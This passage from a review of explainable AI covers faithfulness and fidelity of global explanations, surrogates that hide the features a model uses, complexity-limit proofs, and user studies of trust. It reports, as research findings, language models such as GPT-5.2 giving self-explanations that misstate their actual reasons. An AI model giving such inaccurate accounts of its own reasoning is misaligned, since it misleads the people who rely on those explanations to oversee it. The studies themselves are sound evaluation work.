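| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a version trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |

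Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access. "Access" may be the wrong word, since the model's close relatives did about as well as the model itself. The results fit better with their more specific suggestion that one model explains another well if their activations are similar. This is still useful in practice, because a developer can train a copy of the model with relatively few examples, and a larger model from elsewhere is not necessarily a better choice.

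The reference descriptions used as correct answers in training were also noisy enough that the trained model's own descriptions sometimes predicted activations better. A model that learns from such tools may also learn their mistakes, and Li and colleagues recommend checking its answers with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Each answer concerns only one internal feature or one prompt. The trained model is global only in that people can ask it about any part of the network, and they still have to know what to ask.

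### The aim of a complete account

These percentages measure success at different tasks: a description that predicts when a neuron fires, a graph that covers half the paths for a prompt, and a correct answer about a hint. None of them is the share of a language model's behaviour that people can explain, and they cannot be combined to give that share.

Two leading research groups have moved away from seeking a complete account of how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey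 explains the change mainly by the urgency of that work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and does not argue that a complete account is impossible.

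## Whether a global explanation can be both faithful and comprehensible

In a global explanation, faithfulness can conflict with comprehensibility. A catalogue of four million internal features may describe a language model accurately, but nobody can read it all. The rule "approve if income is high" is easy to read, but it mispredicts the loan model's decision for a quarter of applicants. Several researchers have argued that this conflict is unavoidable, and some have offered proofs. How much the proofs establish depends on the definitions of "faithful" and "comprehensible".

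### Perfect fidelity without faithfulness

Fidelity measures only how often a surrogate's outputs match the model's. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model produces its outputs, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. The statement that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia was faithful to the hospital model, but doctors would find it implausible. Telling a new customer that they were refused a loan because of their low income sounds plausible, but it is unfaithful because the loan model ignores new customers' incomes.

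Fidelity is easy to calculate, so researchers often use it as evidence of faithfulness. Rudin warned that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, and Lakkaraju and Bastani prove in *How do I fool you?* that this is possible even with perfect fidelity. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every case that occurs:

- The model returns 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and otherwise returns 0.
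- The surrogate returns 1 if x₁ is at least 0, and otherwise returns 0.

Because x₁ always equals x₂, the surrogate's outputs always match the model's, so fidelity is 100%. But the model never uses x₁ and the surrogate never uses x₂. If people object to x₂ and approve of x₁, the surrogate will mislead them about the model.

The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the lender has just opened a branch in the north and recruits new customers only there, so all new customers have northern postcodes and all existing customers have southern ones. Suppose also that the model now uses postcode instead of customer status, approving southerners with high income and northerners without high debt. The earlier rule, which approves existing customers with high income and new customers without high debt, matches this model for every applicant. A regulator who read that rule would wrongly conclude that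 the lender does not consider where people live.

When an existing customer with a low income and no high debt moves north, the rule predicts a refusal but the model approves. With postcode included, sixteen combinations of features are possible, but only eight occur among current applicants. The rule and the model agree on all of those eight and disagree on half of the others. An auditor could find the problem by entering invented applications, but not from past records alone. If two functions agree on every combination that anyone could enter, they depend on the same features in the same way, although the programs that compute them may still work differently.

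Real features seldom match perfectly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version of the result for approximate matches. Suppose the best surrogate of any kind disagrees with the original model on 2% of cases, and the best model without postcode disagrees with the original on 3%. Suppose also that leaving postcode out of the best surrogate for this second model raises its disagreement by 1 percentage point. Then some surrogate without postcode disagrees with the original model on at most 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 9% of cases. In their study of bail decisions, surrogates that left out race and gender persuaded many law students to trust a model that used both.

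### Criteria of faithfulness that disagree

Since fidelity is not enough, researchers have proposed criteria that test faithfulness more directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three accepted criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. All three apply to local explanations that give each feature a score:

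- Infidelity uses the scores to predict how the output will change when someone alters the input, and measures the average squared error of these predictions. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. Higher is better.

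In their example, a model has four features and returns 20 when all four are present. Removing just one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed. The table compares three explanations of this output, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness calculated from the top two features.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
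|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The scores in the top row exactly match the effects of removing single features, but they do worst on the other two criteria because feature 1 has a large effect only in combination with others. Features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of just 1.

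The example is artificial, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. But every number in the table is exact, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues trace it to a gap in the concept of faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that these features were enough to produce the output, or that the output would have changed without them. The right criterion depends on how people will use the list.

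One of their examples is the notice in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either problem named in the notice. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting just one leaves the score unchanged.

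Global explanations have the same ambiguity. The claim "Customer status matters as much as income" is true of the loan model if "matters" refers to permutation importance and false if it refers to SAGE.

### Testing explanations by prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a criterion that does not depend on the form of the explanation. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

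gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of outputs correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6/20, or 30%.

They applied this to explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers to questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models saw a question and the explaining model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question from the same dataset, with and without the explanation. The similar question usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the explaining models. By subject, it ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

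Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

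Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still produced gains of 28% to 33%, roughly nine tenths of the gains from the models' own explanations. So most of the benefit came from information that an unrelated model could supply by giving a sensible reason for the answer.

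The results are less encouraging for open-ended behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. The researchers then trained models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. In a related experiment, models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data, so the researchers found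 no evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

Prediction tests miss the same errors as fidelity measures if their questions come from real data. The misleading rule about customer status would pass such a test perfectly, because status and postcode always vary together among past applicants. Mayne and colleagues had good reason to use real data, since invented changes can produce medically inconsistent patients. But testing for the hidden use of a feature requires cases where that feature changes on its own, even if such cases are rare.

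These studies tested explanations of single answers, but the same measure works for global explanations if the test cases come from the whole range of inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the loan model can only guess, and would be right half the time. A reader given the rule "approve if income is high" would be right 75% of the time, a gain of 50%. A reader who applied the full rule correctly would gain 100%.

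### Measuring comprehensibility

The simplest measures of comprehensibility count parts, as MUSE does with rules, conditions and subgroups.

Counts are easy to obtain and need no participants, but they depend on how the explanation is written. The loan model can also be written as a tree with three questions, a tree with five, a table with eight rows, or a formula with four terms and a constant. These all describe the same function, and the counts don't show which is easiest to use. It makes more sense to compare counts within a single format.

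Forward simulation tests comprehension directly by asking people to use an explanation to predict the output for new inputs. According to *How do I fool you?*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predict outputs less accurately when explanations are longer. Lage and colleagues also asked people to check whether an output fits the explanation and to work out how a change to the input would affect the output. Tan and colleagues compared trees with curves and found that format also matters.

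These tests measure comprehension alone if researchers mark answers against the explanation, as they did in the MUSE study, but both comprehension and fidelity if they mark answers against the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes prediction tests marked against the model as a special case of testing faithfulness, in which the predictor has to be a human or a language model.

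Scoring readers on how well they predict the model's outputs can favour a less faithful explanation. Suppose a one-line rule matches the model in 75% of cases, and readers apply it correctly 98% of the time. They will predict the model correctly about 74% of the time, including a few cases in which they misapply the rule and happen to be right. If they apply a longer, perfectly faithful rule correctly only 70% of the time, they will predict the model correctly 70% of the time, so they learn less about the model from the more faithful rule.

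### The complexity gap argument

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that returns the right output for every input. The loan model has a very short program. The argument goes like this:

1. People can understand an explanation only if its shortest program is no longer than some limit.
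2. The model's shortest program is longer than that limit.
3. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, any program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. The model would then have a program within the limit, which contradicts premise 2.
4. So the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input.

The argument is valid and applies to surrogates of any format. Exact explanation is a demanding standard, as counting programs shows. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models that answer yes or no. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in eight million of these models has an exact explanation of that length.

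For a model whose outputs follow no pattern, Rao's proof shows that almost any explanation up to about 18% of the length of a full table of the model's outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims this for almost any explanation shorter than the full table, which is too strong, because a table with 10% of its rows missing is wrong on at most 10% of inputs.

Rao also argues that explanations grow very quickly with the number of features. Suppose a model's output changes by at most L when a feature changes by one unit, and an explanation may be off by at most δ. One can divide the range of each feature into slices and record one output for each combination of slices. With d features, the length of this table grows in proportion to:

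(L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ)

With ten slices per feature, three features need 1,000 entries and thirty need 10³⁰.

This calculation shows that such a table is long enough, but a shorter explanation may exist. For example, a weighted sum of thirty features needs only 31 numbers. Rao tries to rule out shorter explanations by giving a minimum length for all smooth models, but this result cannot be right as stated, because a model that gives everybody the same score has a one-line explanation. Some smooth models do need enormous explanations, however. If the output can rise or dip slightly in each cell of the table, independently of the other cells, there are far more possible models than short programs to describe them. Rao adds that the exponent depends on how the data vary, not on how many columns they have. If records with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead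 of 1,000.

Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from these results. No set of rules can simultaneously secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. A regulator would have to limit the complexity of models, accept some error in the explanations, or give up on people understanding them.

### How much the argument proves

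The conclusion that an explanation errs on at least one input may not matter much. Suppose the lender's model has thirty yes/no features and applies the usual rule, except that it reverses the decision for 1,000 combinations of features that follow no pattern. Describing these exceptions takes more than 20,000 bits, which could easily exceed a reader's limit. But there are over a billion combinations, so the usual rule alone is wrong for fewer than one in a million.

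This is a serious problem for the trilemma, which requires the error to be more than negligible. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but the theorem behind this gives the same minimum error for a gap of a hundred bits as for a gap of a billion. It also measures error in the worst case, so for approve/refuse decisions one mismatch counts as much as a million. The trilemma therefore holds if "negligible" means no errors at all, but Rao has not proved it for the case where "negligible" means rare errors.

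Rare errors can still be important. The 1,000 exceptions might all involve members of a small minority, or an insider might have planted them to get loans for friends. A low average error is reassuring only if somebody has checked which cases the errors affect.

Program length is also an imperfect measure of understanding. A model could turn each application into a number n and approve it if the nth digit of π is odd. The program for this is short and exact, but few people could use it to predict a decision. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that explanations that need complicated decoding only move the problem of interpretation to a later step. Such examples are consistent with the argument, which only requires that comprehensible explanations be short. If anything, they suggest that fewer explanations are comprehensible than length alone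 would indicate.

A long explanation that people could understand would be a better counterexample to premise 1. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) consider a text that repeats "01" a million times, which is long but easy to understand. They reply that a text this regular always has a short equivalent. This reply does not cover explanations that people consult in parts. Nobody keeps a whole tax code in mind, but an accountant can find the clauses that apply to a client. With a good index, a clerk could use 10,000 exact lending rules in the same way. The clerk could not get an overview from the rules, but could use them to answer exact questions about cases and groups.

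Premise 2 is difficult to establish for any particular model. The number of weights in a network sets only an upper limit on its complexity. If somebody trained a network with a million weights to reproduce the eight loan decisions, a program of a few lines could still compute the same function. Rao accepts that simple functions have simple exact explanations. Finding a short program proves that a model is simple, but nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so failing to find one does not prove that the model is complex.

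A model may have a short program that is useless as an explanation. For example, when a network learns a board game by playing against itself, the rules of the game, the training code and the starting random seed together determine every weight, and they may take up far less space than the weights. Premise 2 might therefore be false of this network, although its play would be just as hard to understand.

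Suzuki and Wang give a better reason to believe premise 2 for some models. They prove that, apart from small terms:

average surprise + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

Surprise is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. If the correct outputs are complex and the model performs well, an explanation from which one could compute the model's exact behaviour has to be long. This applies to a model that writes long texts or draws pictures. For the loan model, the correct output is a single yes or no, so the right-hand side of the inequality is tiny and barely limits how short the explanation can be. Treating a long list of decisions as one output would make the inequality informative, but only if the correct decisions followed no short rule. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result covers only completely faithful explanations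 and leave limits on approximate ones to future work.

Finally, both proofs concern explanations that reproduce the model's behaviour, and many questions can be answered without doing that. "Does the model use gender at all?" has an exact one-word answer, however complex the model is. Some informative statements about all inputs are also short. In the loan model, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, and the same could be true of a model with millions of parameters. Finding out whether it is true may take a great deal of computing, but that does not make the statement harder to understand.

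Short exact answers also have limits. A large language model almost certainly uses gender somewhere, if only to choose pronouns, so an auditor would learn very little from a "yes". It would be more useful to know when and how gender affects the output, but that answer may be long. Even if a "no" is reliable, a model could still use gender indirectly, as with marital status on a model card.

### What remains of the conflict

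No short explanation can reproduce a complex model exactly on every input. This follows from the definitions, and it makes a legal demand for "full explainability" unrealistic for complex models, as Rao says. But the proofs do not rule out short explanations with rare errors, exact explanations of part of a model's behaviour or exact answers to narrow questions. Rao proposes that regulators allow for such explanations, with rules that specify the purpose of the explanation, the inputs it has to cover, the error it may have and the forms it may take. Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

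Where a surrogate has to trade accuracy for simplicity, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as a sum to minimise:

error of the surrogate + λ × complexity of the surrogate

The number λ is the weight given to complexity when it is added to error. For the loan model, the error is the share of wrong outputs and the complexity is the number of questions. The total is 0.25 + λ for "Approve if income is high" and 3λ for the exact tree, which has three questions. The exact tree is better if λ is below 0.125. At that value, an extra question is worth asking if it removes at least 12.5 percentage points of error.

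No theorem gives the right value of λ. A new employee who wants a first impression might accept the one-line rule, but an auditor checking the treatment of new customers should not, because the rule is wrong for half of them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate can smooth over groups that the model treats differently, and recommends marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. Here, adding the sentence "This rule does not apply to new customers" would do that.

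## What global explanations do for users

A lender can warn its staff that the rule "approve if income is high" does not apply to new customers. The staff may still overlook the warning, misread it, or trust the model more just because it came with an explanation. Only experiments with people can show which happens.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with such experiments and grouped them by what the researchers measured. Understanding is how well a person knows how the model operates. Researchers either test it, for example by forward simulation, or ask people how well they think they understand. Trust is confidence in the model and willingness to let it decide. Decision quality is how good a person's decisions are with the model's help. (A further group of studies measured usability, such as effort and satisfaction.)

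An explanation can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. An employee who learns that the loan model ignores existing customers' debts may trust it less and still not know which of its decisions to overrule. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model, but had mixed effects on tested understanding, trust and the joint performance of person and model.

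### Global and local explanations compared

Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 photographs as a zebra. Everyone received basic information about the classifier, including its accuracy and some training photographs. One group received nothing else. A second group also saw how much concepts such as "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape" generally matter to the zebra class, and a third saw all of this plus scores for these concepts on each photograph.

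| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The global explanation alone did not help, and may have hurt slightly. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was inherently local and that many photographs were borderline, such as one of a cross between a donkey and a zebra. Someone who knows that stripes matter in general still has to guess whether a particular animal has enough of them.

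The local scores also had an advantage that has little to do with understanding. They measure how much each concept contributed to the probability of "zebra", and the researchers calculated them by running the classifier on the photograph in question, so high scores reveal part of the answer. For the donkey cross, every score was about zero, and the classifier did not predict a zebra. Someone who wants to predict a model's output before running it would not have these scores.

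No group saw only local explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether global explanations added anything. Some participants said they had combined the two, for example by giving more weight to a photograph's score for "animal" than to its score for "colour". Even with both, participants improved only a little, from 68% to 74%, on the 11 photographs that the classifier got wrong, which are the cases where a user most needs to anticipate the model.

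In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 non-expert online participants predictions of coronary heart disease from small decision trees. A local explanation listed the conditions a patient met on the way through the tree. A global explanation listed every rule that led to "high risk" and then identified the one that applied to the patient. After reading each explanation, participants marked the features they thought mattered to the model and rated the explanation on scales reported as 0 to 1.

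| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features misjudged | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| "This explanation is long" | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

As the second row shows, people who had read only one patient's path through a tree felt almost as able to predict the next case as people who had read all the high-risk rules, even though one path reveals little about other patients. The explanation that led to the most errors also got the highest rating for understanding, a mismatch that ratings alone would not have revealed.

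The error rates may make global explanations look worse than they are. For a local explanation, the correct answer was the set of features on the patient's path, while for a global one it was every feature in the tree. Someone who read all the rules but selected only the features that decided the patient's case would have lost marks. Wording also caused mistakes. In the hard versions, about half of the participants or more left out the feature after "even if" in rules such as "high risk if BMI is not healthy, even if not a heavy smoker".

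Sivaprasad and colleagues also sorted participants into three clusters by their answers. Eleven people strongly preferred local explanations. The other 38 rated global ones as more complete and understandable, though 16 of them criticised how the global explanations were written.

### Trust with little to understand

In the experiment reported in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, 449 online workers ran a virtual lemonade stand for small sums of real money. Each day they decided how many cups to make, then saw an advisor's recommendation and could switch to it. The researchers made the advice perfect for several days, then had it fail badly once. Every group got advice of the same quality, and only the label differed.

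The label that the researchers call a global explanation, "Based on data from lemonade stands over several years", had no significant effect on how many people took the advice. Adding that the recommendation was 90% certain raised initial uptake to 73%, compared with an average of 57% for the other algorithmic labels. Uptake also fell less with more detailed labels after the advisor recommended ten cups on a day when nobody bought any. It fell by 41% among people with no explanation, 21% among those who read the certainty figure, and 16% among those who read that the advice used their own past sales and market demand.

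At the end, the researchers asked what people would pay to keep the advisor. People who got algorithmic advice without an explanation offered 1.0 game coins on average, and those who got any of the three explanations offered 1.8. The difference was worth about one and a half US cents, but it was statistically significant for the global label. That label describes the data but not how the advisor turns them into a recommendation, so the experiment shows that a phrase can make advice seem more valuable without telling people how the advisor works.

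More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a better model more than a worse one, which researchers call trust calibration. They analysed 196 responses to an online survey about handwritten-digit classifiers. All participants compared two classifiers using only their accuracy figures. One had scored 99% in a test but only 80% in a further check, and the other 95% and 90%. People rightly trusted the more consistent one more.

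Of these participants, 100 then compared two other classifiers using a map and some example digits. The map shows the whole dataset as points and marks those where the classifier is unsure or easy to fool. Both classifiers had the same accuracy, but people trusted the one with fewer uncertain points more, rating it 2.9 and the other 3.5 on a six-point scale where 1 is the most trusting answer. However, this classifier's uncertain examples were also the badly written digits, where uncertainty is reasonable, so the local evidence favored the same classifier as the global map. When asked what decided their choice, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the examples.

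The visual explanations were no more satisfying than accuracy figures and did not raise trust. Newen and colleagues describe a difference in mistrust as significant, but its p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The instructions also told participants that a darker map meant a more certain classifier, so they could pick the right classifier by comparing shades of blue.

### Understanding an unfair model

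If a model is bad, people who understand it better should trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that they did, in surveys with 818 participants. Most of the surveys used a biased loan model, which approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test. Participants saw seven examples of its decisions with local explanations. They then had to identify the decision, the feature that mattered most, and the features that pushed the decision each way.

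People who answered more of these questions correctly tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they noticed its bias. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust once the researchers accounted for perceived bias. Controlled comparisons also support this explanation, since adding explicit numbers to a chart improved comprehension and lowered trust, while replacing the model with a fairer one raised trust.

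Charts can also hide bias from people who otherwise read them well. In another comparison, Kaufman and colleagues added curves to one version of a chart and simplified the other. Comprehension was almost the same, but people who saw the busier version noticed less bias and trusted the model slightly more. Self-interest affected trust much more than any of the changes to charts and models, which shifted it by less than half a standard deviation. Trust was about 1.3 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them.

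These participants had to infer a general pattern from a few cases, one of which compared a man and a woman who were otherwise identical. A global explanation could have shown them directly how the model treated men and women. No one has tested whether this would have made the bias easier to notice.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) shows how correct information about a model can lead people to support it without good reason. The model in the study predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The model was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive without that comparison.

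Eighty-three online participants judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures for the whole model. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and the real exam results of three similar candidates.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. Accuracy figures alone did not significantly raise agreement or trust, but both groups that saw them rated the model as fairer across races than the group with the least information did (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9). In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender,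 a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

In the bail study, misleading surrogates won law students' trust by leaving out the features that mattered. In this experiment, the figures on the screen were all true, but none of them explained the model. The researchers deliberately withheld the model's rule, which would have given a complete global explanation in one sentence. Their experiment is therefore evidence against surrounding a prediction with statistics, but we can learn little from it about what people would have done with the rule.

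### Bias charts in parole decisions

Knowing that a model is biased might also make people's own decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole based on criminal records adapted from the COMPAS data. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart was a global explanation because it showed the AI's overall racial bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

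Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that gaps based on few decisions are larger by chance. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Someone judging four candidates from each group could easily be right about three in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 percentage points. The last column gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, assuming that each decision is independent.

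| Condition | Decisions | Average gap in the study | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

The gaps in the study are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not evidence that the charts reduced bias. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests there was one.

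If the charts had worked, it would also be hard to say why. The researchers generated the charts' figures at random and paired charts showing high and low bias equally often with each recommendation, so participants could not have learned from a chart when to distrust the advice. Usability ratings for the system fell from 76 out of 100 without AI to 65 with the charts.

### How correct an explanation has to be

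Many global explanations are only approximately right, so it matters how much error people can tolerate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people a set of curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked that stretch. People needed the heat map because the curves had many other peaks and valleys.

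For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that only part of it covered the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
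| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The results for explanations that were 85% and 100% correct were too variable to show whether the small error mattered. At 70%, the explanations had lost nearly all their value, and reducing their correctness further changed little. People's confidence fell less than their performance. In the 70% group, 40% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations.

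The percentages do not apply to surrogates, because 70% overlap is not the same as 70% fidelity. The explanations were also local, but the right-hand column is relevant to global ones, because the rule describes how the AI treats every curve. After 40 examples, only about a quarter of the people with fully correct explanations could state the rule. Even among the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, only 12 could. The rule fits in one sentence, but no group was told it, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have applied it.

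### Whether users want these explanations

In *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, Rozario and Čevora (2023) argue that most work on explainable AI is misdirected. They draw on their experience with clients at Arca Blanca, a consultancy. In their view, users want the kind of reason a person would give, while existing methods help developers improve a model. For instance, a heat map of a chest X-ray shows which region led to a prediction of pneumonia but not how the model got from that region to the diagnosis.

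Rozario and Čevora also describe how some clients preferred to use the simplified explanation in place of the model because it was easy to follow and matched what they already believed, even though it was much less accurate. Other clients mistook associations in the model for causes in the world. Rozario and Čevora recommend thorough testing instead, with data and code open to outsiders. They point out that patients trust medicines because of clinical trials, and that some accepted drugs have no known mechanism.

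The lemonade and bar exam experiments support part of this, since people in both responded to information that did not explain the model. But testing is not a full substitute, because somebody has to decide what to test. The bar exam model would do well in any test that reported only overall accuracy. To find its flaw, testers would have to compare candidates by combinations of race and gender, and they would learn to do this from a global explanation. A good test result also doesn't help a refused loan applicant find out which fact to contest.

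Judging by Liao and colleagues' interviews with designers, users also often ask simpler questions than Rozario and Čevora assume, such as whether a model uses a certain feature. The criticism is therefore a good reason not to give users a developer's charts, but it doesn't justify withholding a relevant fact about the model.

### When a global explanation helped, and how strong the evidence is

Information about a whole model helped people in these experiments when their task concerned the whole model and they could see the answer directly. People who had to choose between two classifiers could see from the digit maps which one was more often unsure. Tan and colleagues showed additive curves to people with some training in machine learning, some of whom could see the rush hour in them. The zebra task required a prediction about one unusual photograph, and a global explanation helped at most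 with interpreting the local scores. Length also mattered, since errors in the heart disease study rose with the size of the tree.

None of the experiments shows that a global explanation by itself improved users' decisions. The parole study came closest to testing this, and its result may be due to chance.

The models were also much simpler than many in use. The heart disease trees had between 6 and 10 endpoints, and the biased loan model used five features. In the lemonade, parole and curve experiments, the researchers simulated the AI, which gave them control but meant there was no real model for participants to understand.

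Most participants were online workers with little at stake. In the heart disease study, 82% of participants were aged 30 or under, while the patients in the scenarios were over 60. The people deciding on parole were not judges. A patient or a judge might read more carefully, or might have firm expectations that are hard for an explanation to change.

Each experiment also lasted only a single session, typically 12 minutes to an hour. This could put global explanations at a disadvantage, because an overview takes time to learn and may help only over many later cases. A fairer comparison would give separate groups no explanation, a local one, a global one or both, and test each group over several weeks on single cases and on the model's general behaviour.

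## What global explanations do for developers and scientists

Most people in these user experiments saw a model for an hour or less and could not change it. Developers and scientists can follow up on an explanation by editing the model, collecting other data or running an experiment. The evidence that global explanations help is better for this group, but it depends on what they are looking for.

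### The asthma rule

The best-known success is the pneumonia case, in which models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace it to a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning for deciding which patients needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate program learned written rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team asked doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals had usually sent these patients directly to intensive care, and that aggressive treatment was behind the pattern.

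The rule came from a different model, but the team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew how to fix it, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, because it was simple enough to read. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

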